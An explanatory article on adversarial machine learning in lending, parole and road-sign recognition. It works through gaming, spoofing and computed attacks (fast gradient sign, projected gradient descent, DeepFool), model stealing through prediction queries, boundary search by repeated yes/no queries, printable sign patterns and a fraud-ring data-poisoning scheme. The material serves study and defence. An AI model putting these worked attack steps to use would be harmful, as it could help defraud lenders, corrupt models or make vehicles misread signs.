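# How statistical models for lending, parole and driving can be fooled, and why the problem remains unsolved

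## How a model trained on past cases reaches a decision

Banks use statistical models to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan, parole boards use them to predict whether a prisoner will offend again after release, and carmakers use them to identify whether a red shape ahead is a stop sign. Each model is a formula that someone fits to past cases with known answers and then applies to new cases. The formula's inputs are called *features*, such as an applicant's stated income, a prisoner's age at first arrest, or the brightness of one pixel.

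People who gain from a particular decision can sometimes get it by changing the features without changing the facts. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace research on this problem to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues showed that changing a few well-chosen words could get a spam email past a filter while leaving it readable. The problem drew wider attention in 2014, after Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small for a person to notice could make a neural network (a model built from many layers of simple fitted calculations) mislabel a photograph.

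### From past cases to a score

Lenders build credit scores roughly as the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) describes. They start with a sample of old accounts that shows what was known about each borrower before the outcome and whether the borrower defaulted. Defaults are scarce, but by a traditional rule of thumb, the sample needs at least 1,500 of them. Lenders then choose the best predictors from hundreds of features drawn from credit records and use a statistical procedure to give each one a weight.

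Here is a small loan score of that type. It is invented, and no lender uses it:

log-odds of repayment = 0.2 + 0.6 × stated income − 0.9 × card utilisation − 0.7 × late payments

Card utilisation is the share of a credit limit in use. All three features are measured in standard deviations from the mean, so an average applicant has a zero for each. The odds of repayment are the probability of repayment divided by the probability of default, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A log-odds value z converts back to a probability through 1 / (1 + e^−z). A real score of this form, called a logistic regression, uses the weights that make the recorded outcomes most probable. Those weights can be quite different from the ones here. For example, the economist David Durand found no relation between income and risk in most samples of cash loans from the 1930s.

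The invented lender approves a loan if the probability of repayment is at least 75%, which is odds of three to one, or log-odds of 1.099. An average applicant has log-odds of 0.2, or a 55% probability of repayment, and is refused. The lender chooses this threshold on financial grounds rather than learning it from past loans. If a default costs three times what a repaid loan earns, lending breaks even at 75%.

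Because the score is a sum, strength in one feature can make up for weakness in another. An applicant one standard deviation below the mean on income, utilisation and late payments scores 0.2 − 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.2, or 77%, and gets the loan. A loan officer who required applicants to meet each standard separately, as the Federal Reserve says officers often did, might have rejected this applicant for low income. Adding the features together also means that someone trying to raise a score dishonestly can work on whichever feature is easiest to change.

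Scorecards grew out of cruder points systems. Kiviat (2019) describes early ones that gave professionals more points than labourers, and companies lent to anyone above a set total. Historians usually name Durand's *Risk Elements in Consumer Instalment Financing* (1941) as the first statistical study. It compared good loans with bad ones and found longer job tenure and more bank accounts among the good ones. Martha Poon, who has studied how firms build scorecards, finds the study's influence on later systems unclear. William Fair and Earl Isaac founded FICO in 1956 (Marketplace, *The history of credit score algorithms*). By the end of the 1970s, most of the largest American banks and card issuers used scoring.

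*Parole Prediction* (Schuessler, 1955) describes how the sociologist Ernest Burgess used the records of 3,000 parolees from three Illinois prisons to build a 21-item table for predicting parole violations, published in 1928. A man earned one point for each item that placed him in a group with a below-average violation rate. Of the men with 16 to 21 points, 1.5% violated parole; of those with 2 to 4 points, 76% did. Federal authorities later adopted a similar device, the Salient Factor Score, which used six items of criminal history, according to the U.S. Parole Commission (2002).

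Louisiana now uses a score called TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry), which LSU helped to develop. LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021) claims that the tool draws on 15 years of data about more than 100,000 releases and is at least 80% accurate, compared with 62% for its predecessor. Guessing that nobody would return to prison gives a baseline of 53% to 58% accuracy, because the same article reports a five-year return rate that fell from 47% to 42%.

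Under Louisiana's *RS 15:574.2*, a prisoner can get parole only if an approved instrument rates them low-risk, and still needs a clean disciplinary record and a unanimous vote. ProPublica and Verite News reported in April 2025 that about 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, had moderate or high risk ratings, though not all of them would have been eligible anyway. Pennsylvania's board, by contrast, received machine-learning forecasts as advice. *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions* (2017) found that the forecasts had no apparent effect on how many prisoners the board released, but changed which ones. An error in the score therefore does more harm in Louisiana, because the board there cannot overrule it in the prisoner's favour.

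A road-sign classifier works from far more features, and no person selects them. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012) published a benchmark of more than 50,000 images of German signs in 43 classes. Even a small colour image, 32 pixels square, contains 3,072 numbers. A neural network uses these numbers to compute a score for every class, and the software reports the class with the highest score. INI, the research institute in Bochum that runs the benchmark, lists accuracies on its results page of 98.84% for humans, 99.46% for the committee of networks entered in the 2011 competition and 99.71% for the best entry.

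### What a good test result covers

Such percentages, like every fitted score, apply to new cases only if those cases arise in the same way as the past ones. The process that generated the past cases is called the *training distribution*. For parole, the National Institute of Corrections says that an instrument suits people who share the characteristics of the sample it was based on. This condition can fail even when no one cheats. Durand warned that his formulae came from loans that lenders had already screened, so they were useful only for a second screening. Similarly, prisoners whom no board ever released leave no parole outcome to learn from.

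Developers test a model on past cases that they did not use to fit it. For newer versions of TIGER, LSU describes ten-fold cross-validation, in which the analyst splits the cases into ten parts, fits the model on nine, tests it on the tenth, and repeats until each part has served once as the test set. This guards against a model that has merely memorised its examples, but the test cases still come from the same past releases as the rest. The share of unaltered test cases that the model classifies correctly is called *clean accuracy*. It estimates how often the model will be right about a case drawn at random from the training distribution.

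An attacker chooses inputs deliberately instead of drawing them at random. Suppose a sign classifier errs on one in a million ordinary camera images. A test on 10,000 such images has a 99% chance of including none of the errors, which would give the classifier a perfect score. But an attacker who can work out which images cause errors can present one every time. How often the attacker succeeds depends on the search for errors and on what the attacker can change, and the test measured neither.

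Ranking models by clean accuracy can lead a buyer to choose the wrong one, so it cannot replace testing them under attack. Biggio and Roli illustrate this with hypothetical curves for two classifiers facing attacks of growing strength. The classifier that is more accurate without an attack becomes less accurate than the other as the attacks get stronger.

### Error, shift, gaming and spoofing

Even a perfectly fitted score leads to some wrong decisions by chance. Among applicants it gives an 80% chance of repaying, one in five will still default. This is *random error*, and a lender can cover the losses through the interest rate. Chance also affects how a model is fitted, because the cases used to fit it are only a sample. Schuessler reports that George Vold randomly divided 1,192 Minnesota parole cases into two halves and found that the same score corresponded to somewhat different violation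 rates in each.

*Distribution shift* is any difference between the cases used to build a model and the cases it is now applied to, and it can happen without anyone trying to fool the model. Illinois based its 1938 parole table on releases from 1925 to 1935. When Michael Hakeem compared its forecasts with the outcomes of 1,108 parolees from 1939 and 1940, fewer of them had violated parole than the table predicted at every score, by about 13 percent on average. Lloyd Ohlin found the same pattern in 8,013 later cases, and Schuessler attributed the failure to major social changes. Ohlin proposed revising the table each year using the first-year results of recent parolees. Such revisions can keep up with changes that nobody causes deliberately, but they are less effective against people who study each revision and respond to it.

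*Gaming* means changing a measured feature to improve a score without changing the outcome that the score predicts. For example, an applicant might pay down a credit card the day before the issuer reports the balance, then borrow the money back the day after. The reported utilisation is accurate, but the applicant is no more likely to repay than before. Clearing the debt for good would give the lender reason to raise the score, but the lender cannot distinguish the two cases from the utilisation figure alone.

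*Spoofing* means giving a model an input designed to get a decision that the true facts would not support. Submitting a forged payslip is spoofing, and so is altering a stop sign so that a car's software reads it as a speed limit. The spoofer may guess what will work. If they instead calculate a change, usually a slight one, to make the model err, the result is an *adversarial example*.

These distinctions matter because the same number of errors can do very different amounts of harm. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) use the example of a loan approved by mistake. An ordinary borrower may repay anyway, or a court may compel repayment, but an attacker may already have moved the money to a jurisdiction that will not cooperate, and the loss could be orders of magnitude larger. They still conclude that most companies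 do not need models built to resist attack, because attacks are often unlikely and other safeguards are available. That conclusion depends on who has access to the inputs, which varies a good deal between lending, parole and driving.

### Who controls the inputs

| Field and input | Who controls it | How far anyone can verify it | Who gains from an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending: stated income and employment | The applicant | Well, if the lender asks for tax or payroll records; poorly, if it accepts the form as written | An applicant who would otherwise get a refusal |
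| Lending: card balances and late payments | Creditors and credit-reporting agencies keep the record; the applicant moves the balance by paying or borrowing | Against the creditor's books, though files have gaps | An applicant whose bad debt is missing from the file |
| Parole: convictions, age at first arrest, past revocations | Police, courts and prison record keepers | Against court and prison files | The prisoner, if the risk comes out too low; officials who fear blame for a release, if it comes out too high |
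| Parole: work history and other answers a prisoner gives | The prisoner, and the officer who enters the answer | With difficulty, above all for old or informal work | The same people as in the row above |
| Driving: the appearance of a sign | The road authority, and anyone beside the road | Partly, against a stored map or earlier camera frames | A vandal or saboteur; the car's occupants only lose |

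Lenders long ago stopped relying on the applicant's word alone. The Federal Reserve notes that borrowers with poor credit histories have a reason to hide them, and in the late nineteenth century firms began pooling what lenders knew. By 2007 the American credit-reporting agencies were collecting data from more than 30,000 sources. No law required those sources to report, so a file could omit a debt even if the borrower had hidden nothing.

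A *mutable feature* is one that the person being scored can change or misstate. In the invented score, stated income and utilisation are mutable, but a late payment already on file mostly is not. Parole scores tend to use fixed features. Calvin Alexander, a 70-year-old Louisiana prisoner who lost his parole hearing because of a moderate TIGER rating, told ProPublica and Verite News that officials had said he could do nothing to change it. A score like that is hard for a prisoner to game, but nothing he does in prison to reform can improve it, and whoever keeps the records has more influence over the result than he does.

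### What an attacker wants, knows and can change

Whether a model is secure depends on the attacker. Biggio and Roli describe attackers by their goal, their knowledge and their ability to alter the data. A loan applicant, for example, wants one specific result, approval, and doesn't want to disrupt the lender's other business, while someone who defaces a stop sign may be satisfied with any misreading.

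In a *white-box* attack the attacker knows the training data, the features, the type of model and its fitted weights. For the invented score, that includes the three weights and the 75% threshold. In a *black-box* attack the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the answers. In a *grey-box* attack the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the features but not the weights, and fits a substitute model to similar data. Biggio and Roli doubt that anyone attacks in total ignorance, since even an outsider knows what task the model performs and roughly what data it needs. *SoK* (2024), a survey of what attackers know, also covers their access to data and computing power and their knowledge of the training code and settings.

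The *perturbation budget*, written ε, limits how far the attacker may change an input. Raff and colleagues give the usual formal version. The attacker replaces an input x, whose correct answer is y, with an altered input x′ such that

‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y,

where f is the model and the bars measure the size of the change. With p = 2 the measure is straight-line distance; with p = ∞ it is the largest change to any single feature. In image research a small ε usually stands in for the requirement that a person should notice nothing.

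That single number is a poor fit for models that score people. An applicant can easily overstate income by a full standard deviation, but cannot remove one late payment from a creditor's books. Real attacks must also still serve their purpose. Biggio and Roli point out that malicious software must still run after its author has disguised it. A realistic budget for the invented score would therefore set a separate limit, and perhaps a separate penalty, on changes to each of the three features. The average applicant is 0.899 short of the threshold, and those limits determine whether a false application can make up the difference.

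## How an input that fools a model is computed

The average applicant to the invented lender scores 0.2 and needs 1.099 for approval. Suppose this applicant cannot change the late payments but can move each of the other two features by up to 0.6 standard deviations, by overstating income on the form and briefly paying down a card. Income has a weight of 0.6, so overstating it by 0.6 adds 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Utilisation has a weight of −0.9, so lowering it by 0.6 adds 0.54. The score rises to 1.10, just over the 75% threshold, and the lender approves the loan.

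This attack takes no trial and error, because the sign of each weight gives the direction in which to move the feature. The best false application moves both features to their limits. Either change alone would fail, since overstating income brings the score only to 0.56 and lowering utilisation only to 0.74. Together they succeed only narrowly. With limits of 0.59 instead of 0.6, the best false application scores 1.085 and the lender refuses it.

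### Why many inputs make it easier

The loan score is a *linear* model, a weighted sum of its inputs. If no input may move by more than ε, the most that an attacker can shift the score is

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|),

where the w's are the weights of the n inputs that the attacker can change. In the loan score the two mutable weights add up to 1.5 in size, and 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that this sum can grow with the number of inputs while ε stays too small to notice. For example, a colour image 32 pixels square has 3,072 values, which can be scaled to run from 0 to 1. If a linear model's weights are all 0.01 in size, some positive and some negative, changing one value by 8/255, about 3% of the range, shifts the score by only 0.0003. Changing every value by that amount, each in the direction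 that raises the score, shifts it by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96, which is more than the average loan applicant's shortfall.

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If each value moves up or down by 8/255 at random, most of the effects cancel, and the shift has a standard deviation of 0.01 × 8/255 × √3,072 ≈ 0.017, about 55 times smaller than the computed shift. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found a similar gap with handwritten digits. Accuracy was still about 50% under random noise that left the digits hardly readable, but computed changes about a sixteenth of that size reduced it to zero. Testing a model on grainy photographs therefore tells a developer little about how it will perform against an attacker.

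In the linear argument, the shift grows with the number of inputs only if the weights don't shrink as inputs are added. If a sharper camera splits each pixel into four and the fitted model gives each new pixel a quarter of the old weight, the sum of the weights doesn't change. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) reports that critics of the argument built a linear classifier without the weakness and found that extra inputs did not make attacks more effective. Neural networks also aren't linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a network's output bends more often along the direction of a computed attack than along a random one, which contradicts the assumption that the network is close to linear there. The sum is therefore exact for a linear loan score but only a rough estimate of the shift for a road-sign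 classifier.

### Following the gradient

In a neural network, the effect of brightening one pixel depends on all the others, so no single weight describes it. An attacker instead uses the *gradient*, a list with one number per input giving how fast the output changes as that input rises slightly from its present value. For a linear score, the gradient is the list of weights. Developers already compute gradients to fit a network's weights to past cases, using a procedure called backpropagation that works backwards through the layers. The attacker uses the same procedure to adjust the input while keeping the weights fixed.

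Biggio, Corona and colleagues used gradients to get malicious PDF files past a detector (*Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, 2017, first appeared in 2013). The detector's inputs were counts of keywords in each file's structure. Adding a keyword is easy, but removing one may corrupt the file, so they only let the counts go up. Their program repeatedly took a small step in the direction that most reduced the "malicious" score, returning to a permitted point whenever a step broke a limit. Against a linear detector set to flag 0.5% of harmless files by mistake, 5 to 10 extra keywords were almost always enough to avoid detection. The program mostly kept adding the same keyword, because the gradient of a linear model is the same everywhere.

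The neural networks in this experiment looked much harder to fool at first. Their output was nearly flat around most of the malicious files, so the gradient was close to zero and the search had no direction to follow. When Biggio and colleagues also made the search favor files that resembled known harmless ones, the networks failed far more often. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a model is secure. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a review of attacks on PDF detectors, says these results were the first to show that non-linear malware detectors were vulnerable, contrary to an earlier report.

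Goodfellow and colleagues cut the search down to a single step, which they called the *fast gradient sign method*:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its correct label and θ the model's weights. J is the *loss*, a number that rises as the model gives the correct label a lower probability, and ∇ₓ J is its gradient with respect to x. The attacker runs the image through the network, computes the gradient once, keeps only its signs, and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. To get a particular wrong label, the attacker replaces y with that label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

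For logistic regression, this method is exact and amounts to the calculation that fooled the invented lender. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a logistic model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Moving each pixel by a quarter of the brightness range raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. People can see this change but can still read the digits. A neural network for all ten digits misread 89.4% of the altered images and gave its answers an average probability of 97.6%. Far smaller steps can work on photographs. The researchers changed one network's label for a photograph with a step equal to the smallest brightness difference that an ordinary image file can store.

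One step works well only if the gradient points in roughly the same direction along the whole way. *Projected gradient descent* takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α × sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₜ, y)))

The step size is α, and Π is the projection, which returns any point outside the permitted set to the nearest point inside it. If the budget limits the change to each pixel, projecting means trimming every pixel back to within ε of its original value. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this the standard attack and started each run from a random point within the budget. For small colour photographs they allowed a change of 8 brightness levels out of 255 and took seven steps of 2. Without the projection, those steps could have changed a pixel by 14 levels.

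The extra steps matter most against models trained to withstand attack. One such digit classifier kept 95.6% accuracy against the single-step method and 89.3% against 100 steps from each of 20 random starts. Mądry and colleagues also started the search from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjecture that no attack relying only on gradients will do much better, but their searches could all have missed a rare, more damaging input.

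### Finding the smallest change

The attacks above fix the size of the change and look for the greatest effect. An attacker who wants to avoid notice may prefer to fix the effect and look for the smallest change. Szegedy and colleagues had set the problem up this way in 2013. For an image x and a chosen wrong label l, they looked for the change r that would

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l,

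with every pixel value staying between 0 and 1. Solving this exactly for a neural network is hard, so they minimised a weighted sum of two things, the size of the change and the loss for the wrong label. They then adjusted the weighting to find the smallest change that still produced that label. They report that they succeeded for every image they tried, on all the networks they studied.

Their method was slow. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, found a faster one by starting from the linear case, where the answer is a formula. If f(x) = 0 marks the boundary between two decisions, the shortest route to it is

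r = −f(x) × w / ‖w‖₂²,

where ‖w‖₂² is the sum of the squared weights. For the average loan applicant, f is the score minus the threshold, or −0.899, and the squares of the two mutable weights add up to 1.17. The formula gives an increase of 0.46 standard deviations in income and a cut of 0.69 in utilisation. More of the change falls on the feature with the larger weight, and the straight-line distance is 0.83, slightly less than the 0.85 of moving both features by 0.6.

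To attack a network, DeepFool repeats this calculation:

1. It replaces the network near the current image with a linear approximation.
2. It measures the distance to the approximate boundary with every other class and picks the nearest.
3. It moves the image to that boundary and checks the real network's label.
4. If the label has not changed, it starts again from the new image.

At the end it lengthens the total change by about 2%, to make sure that the image lands on the far side.

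On two networks that classify photographs, DeepFool's changes were 13 and 25 times smaller than those from the fast gradient sign method. They took about ten times as long to compute, but still less than a second. The comparison slightly favours DeepFool, because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the changes by straight-line distance, while the fast gradient sign method limits the change to each pixel. DeepFool takes the shortest route available at each step, which doesn't guarantee the smallest change overall.

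The choice of distance measure changes what counts as a small attack. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, built separate attacks for three measures: the number of pixels changed, the straight-line distance and the largest change to any pixel. They fooled one well-known photograph classifier by altering only the last binary digit of each pixel value, an invisible change. A loan applicant might care more about the number of entries changed, since each false entry is one more thing for the lender to check. By that measure, the smallest attack leaves income alone and lowers utilisation by one standard deviation.

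### Attacks without access to the model

All of these calculations use the model's weights, which a lender or carmaker can keep secret. An outsider can instead fit a substitute model, compute an input that fools it, and try that input on the real model. This works if the attack *transfers*, meaning that an input computed to fool one model also fools a different one.

Szegedy and colleagues measured how often images computed to fool one digit classifier also fooled another, and the rates varied widely. Images computed on one linear classifier fooled another, fitted with different settings, 87% of the time. Images computed on a network with 200 units in each of its two hidden layers fooled a similar network with 100 units per layer 20% of the time. Images computed on one of the linear classifiers fooled that smaller network only 2% of the time. Some of the middling rates overstate transfer.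 One heavily simplified classifier misread 23% of the images computed on another model, but it also misread 21% of the unaltered ones.

Attackers can improve transfer by making the substitute resemble the target. Biggio and colleagues fitted a substitute to just 100 files labelled by the target, and did almost as well as with full access to the target. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, did not need a large set of real examples. They started with a few inputs, such as ten images of each digit, had the target label them, and fitted a substitute to the labels. They then used the substitute's gradients to create new inputs in the directions where its output was changing, had the target label those, and fitted the substitute again. Querying the target with random noise had failed to produce a usable copy.

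The attack worked on models hosted by three companies. A MetaMind model misclassified 84% of the images that Papernot and colleagues computed on their substitutes, a Google model 89% and an Amazon model 96%. The researchers think the attack worked because the gradients of the substitute and the target were correlated. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) describes attacks on the Amazon and Google services made without knowing which type of model either company was using. The experimenters in the 2016 study attacked models in their own accounts, so these were laboratory results on commercial software and harmed nobody.

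A second approach is to query the target directly. A simple score is very easy to copy this way if it returns exact probabilities. Suppose the invented lender had an online form that returned them. An application with average values throughout would get 55%, which converts to log-odds of 0.2, the constant in the formula. Raising income by one standard deviation would get 69%, or log-odds of 0.8, so the weight on income must be 0.6. Two more queries would reveal the other two weights. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) reports attacks that solve equations for the weights in this way, including attacks on two commercial services. Larger models take more queries to copy. *Attacking Machine Learning models as part of a cyber kill chain* (2017) gives an average of 54,100 queries for a perfect copy of a network with only 20 hidden units, and notes that a company may retune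 its model daily anyway.

An attacker can also estimate the gradient without building a copy of the model, by nudging one input value at a time up and down and recording how the returned probability changes. Testing every value in an image with 3,072 values takes 6,144 queries per step. *Security and Privacy Issues in Deep Learning* (2018) lists ways to reduce the number, such as searching over fewer dimensions and testing the most important pixels first.

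An attacker who sees only a yes or no can still find the model's decision boundary with enough queries. Suppose the lender refuses the average application and approves one that claims an income two standard deviations higher. The attacker tries the halfway point, an increase of 1, and is refused. The lender then approves 1.5 and refuses 1.25. Each query halves the gap, and after ten of them the attacker knows how much to overstate the income to within 0.002 standard deviations. Real applicants rarely get that many tries. Papernot and colleagues note that making many queries makes an attacker easy to detect, and a prisoner facing a parole board can't submit trial versions of his own record.

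### Patterns that survive printing

The image attacks described so far alter the numbers that go into the classifier. Someone beside a road can alter only the sign, which the camera then records from changing distances, at an angle and in any light. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) lists some 50 attack methods and marks only two as physical.

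The linear calculation helps to explain why, because the shift of 0.96 depended on every pixel changing in the direction of its own weight. If the camera moves slightly, each part of the pattern falls on a neighbouring pixel, whose weight may have the opposite sign. If the signs of neighbouring weights are unrelated, the pattern then does no better than random noise, and the shift falls to around 0.017.

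One of the two methods, *expectation over transformation*, deals with this by optimising the pattern for many views at once. The attacker looks for the change δ that maximises

the average, over random views t, of J(θ, t(x + δ), y).

Each t simulates a photograph by rotating, shrinking, darkening or blurring the sign. At each step the attacker's software draws a batch of these views, computes the gradient of the loss for each, and adjusts the pattern along the average. Averaging cancels effects that depend on one exact alignment and reinforces those that work from most positions. The attacker can also confine the change to a region the size of a sticker and to colours that a printer can reproduce. The resulting change is usually visible to people. If the simulated views leave out rain or glare, there is no reason to expect the pattern to work in either. Researchers have tested such patterns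 on real road signs, with mixed results.

### What changes with tables of data

A loan file or a prisoner's record differs from an image in ways that both limit and help an attacker. Some features are categories. An applicant either rents or owns a home, so a small step along the gradient doesn't produce a valid value. Biggio and colleagues suggest moving to the valid neighbour that best matches the gradient's direction. Many models for tables are collections of decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. Their output changes in jumps, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere and the attacker has to search without it.

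When some features are fixed, an attacker has to change the others more. The loan applicant, who cannot change late payments, must move each of the other two features by 0.6 standard deviations. If late payments could be changed as well, moving each of the three by 0.41 would be enough. Parole scores built on criminal history leave an attacker much less to change.

Features must also agree with one another. An applicant aged 22 cannot plausibly claim 15 years with one employer, and a lender is likely to question a stated income that doesn't match the job title. But links between features can also help the attacker. If a score used both income and the ratio of debt to income, one false income figure would improve both. The attacker also has to turn the computed numbers into something real, such as a payslip that shows the required figure.

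The features differ in cost as well. Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary on the Table*, write the attacker's problem in a general form that allows for this:

minimise c(δ) − U(f(x + δ), y), over permitted changes δ,

where c is the cost of the change and U is what the resulting decision is worth to the attacker. Suppose that overstating income costs the loan applicant 1 unit per standard deviation, and that lowering utilisation costs 3, because it means finding real money for a few days. Income now gives more score per unit of cost, although its weight is smaller. The cheapest attack overstates income by 1.5 standard deviations, costs 1.5 and leaves the card alone. If the lender's checks limit the overstatement to 0.5, the applicant must make up the rest through utilisation and the total cost rises to about 2.5. Anyone to whom the loan is worth less than that has no reason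 to try. The lender has added a unit of cost to the attack without changing a single weight.

Kazoom and colleagues also built an attack on tabular data that uses only the model's decisions. It makes larger and larger valid changes to an input until the decision flips, then repeatedly halves the gap between the original and changed inputs to find the boundary between the two decisions. Finally, it moves features back towards their true values one at a time, as long as the decision stays wrong. They claim success rates above 90% on models ranging from classical classifiers to language models, but that figure depends heavily on which changes they count as valid. An entry can be within the permitted range for its column even if no applicant could document it. The attack also ranks features by their influence on the model, and estimating that influence normally takes many more queries unless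 the attacker already has a substitute model.

### Corrupting the training data

The attacks above change a model's input and leave the model alone. Someone who can tamper with the past cases used to fit the model can change the model itself, which is called *data poisoning*. A fraud ring might take out hundreds of small loans under invented identities that share some unusual feature, repay them all, and wait for the lender to refit its score. The new weights would count that feature in an applicant's favor, and the ring could then borrow large sums and disappear. Poisoning takes longer than the other attacks and requires a way into the records, but it alters every later decision that depends on the corrupted weights, including decisions about people who had no part in it. Checking each new application for false entries does not repair the damage, because the entries may all be true.

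## Why accurate models remain easy to fool

Developers usually fit a model by minimising its average error on past cases. With θ for the weights and J for the loss, they look for the weights that make

E[J(θ, x, y)]

as small as possible, where E is the average over inputs x and correct answers y from the training distribution. A developer who expects an attack has a different aim, which is to minimise

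E[max J(θ, x + δ, y)],

where the maximum covers every change δ that the budget permits. Each past case now counts at its worst instead of as it arose. In the invented loan score, take a past defaulter who could have moved income and utilisation by 0.6 standard deviations each. That person would enter the second average with a score 0.9 higher than the recorded one.

Researchers agree that ordinary fitting gives weight to any feature that helped predict the outcome, even if someone could easily change that feature. After more than a decade, they still disagree about why a classifier that beats people on ordinary images can misclassify a slightly altered version of almost any of them (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*).

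### Many weak features against one reliable one

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives an example simple enough to solve exactly. Each case has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. The other d features each vary independently around a mean of η × y, with a standard deviation of 1. If η is 3/√d and d is 3,072, the number of values in a small colour image, that mean is only 0.054 from zero, and each of these features has the same sign as y just 52% of the time.

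The average of the weak features has a mean of 3/√d on the correct side of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√d. Because the mean is three standard deviations from zero, the average is on the correct side about 99.9% of the time, and a developer who minimises average error will rely on it heavily. An attacker can then shift every weak feature by 6/√d, or 0.11, towards the wrong label. This moves the mean to three standard deviations on the wrong side, and accuracy falls to about 0.1%. A classifier that used only the first feature would be right 95% of the time with or without the attack, because a shift of 0.11 cannot turn +1 into a negative number.

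Tsipras and colleagues prove that no cleverer classifier escapes the problem. If the first feature is right with probability q, and the attacker can move each feature by at least 2η, then

robust accuracy ≤ q / (1 − q) × clean error rate.

When q is 0.95, a classifier's robust accuracy can be at most 19 times its error rate on clean data. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the limit is also 95%, which a classifier can reach by using only the first feature.

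The multiplier comes from how often the first feature conflicts with the weak ones. In 5% of ordinary cases, the first feature is wrong and the weak features, taken together, are nearly always right. A classifier with 99% accuracy must get at least four-fifths of these cases right, which it does by following the weak features. After the attack, the same kind of conflict occurs in 95% of cases, but now the weak features are wrong. The classifier still follows them at least four-fifths of the time, so it is right in at most a fifth of that 95%.

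More data would not help, since the bound covers even a classifier built from the exact data distribution. The bound assumes that the first feature is an imperfect predictor of the label, that it is independent of the weak features once the label is known, and that the attacker can make the weak features look exactly as they would under the opposite label. Together these assumptions rule out a classifier that is both robust and nearly perfect, which Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge is implicit in the example. They respond to the objection that people seem to be such classifiers for photographs by noting that people score below the best models on some benchmarks, including the German road signs, perhaps because people ignore patterns that predict well but break easily.

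Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data in a small test, where they trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that had almost no correlation with the digit, while training on the worst permitted inputs gave none to pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold set by ε. A classifier trained in the ordinary way on only the most correlated pixels resisted attack. Each time they added less correlated pixels, its accuracy on unaltered images rose and its accuracy under attack fell. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) reports a similar trade-off across 18 models that classify photographs.

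### Learning from images that look mislabelled

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment to test whether modern networks rely on fragile patterns in photographs. Weak pixels in handwritten digits don't show that they do. The paper defines a pattern as any number computed from an image, such as a measure of how furry it looks. A pattern is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robustly useful if it still correlates with the label after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to the image. The paper calls patterns that are useful but not robustly useful *non-robust features*. "Fragile patterns" describes them better than "weak pixels" because each may depend on thousands of pixels.

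"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes an experiment with CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as dogs, frogs and trucks. The researchers trained an ordinary network on these photographs. For every training image, they then picked a new label, computed a small change that made the network choose that label, and stored the altered image under it. To a person, the altered images were still clear photographs, but the labels were wrong, so a picture of a dog might be labelled a frog. The researchers trained a new network on only these altered images and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

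With the new labels picked at random, the fresh network classified 63.3% of the test photographs correctly. Guessing would get about 10% right, and normal training gets 95.3%. The computed changes were the only consistent link between the training images and their labels, so they must have contained information about real frogs and trucks. On larger photographs sorted into nine groups of animals, a fresh network trained the same way got 87.9% right, compared with 96.6% for normal training.

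A harsher version of the experiment moved every label to the next class in the list, so all dogs, for example, were labeled as frogs. Visible shapes predicted these labels perfectly, but a network that relied on them would label every real dog a frog. The fresh network still classified 43.7% of ordinary test photographs correctly, or 64.4% of the larger ones. It had learned the fragile patterns even though the obvious shapes also predicted its training labels.

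Ilyas and colleagues also tried removing the fragile patterns. They took a network trained to resist attack and, for each training photograph, built a substitute that produced nearly the same activity in that network's last internal layer. Each substitute started as an unrelated photograph, so its other patterns had no systematic link to the label. An ordinary network trained on the substitutes classified 85.4% of unaltered test images correctly, and 48.2% when attacks could shift each image by a straight-line distance of up to 0.25, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Ordinary training on the original photographs gave 95.3% and 4.5%. Control substitutes built from a non-robust network gave almost no robustness. The training procedure was the same each time, which suggests that the data is one source of the weakness.

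If different networks learn the same fragile patterns from the same kind of data, an attack computed on one should also fool the others. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the mislabelled images. The designs that learned most from those images were also fooled most often by attacks computed on the original network.

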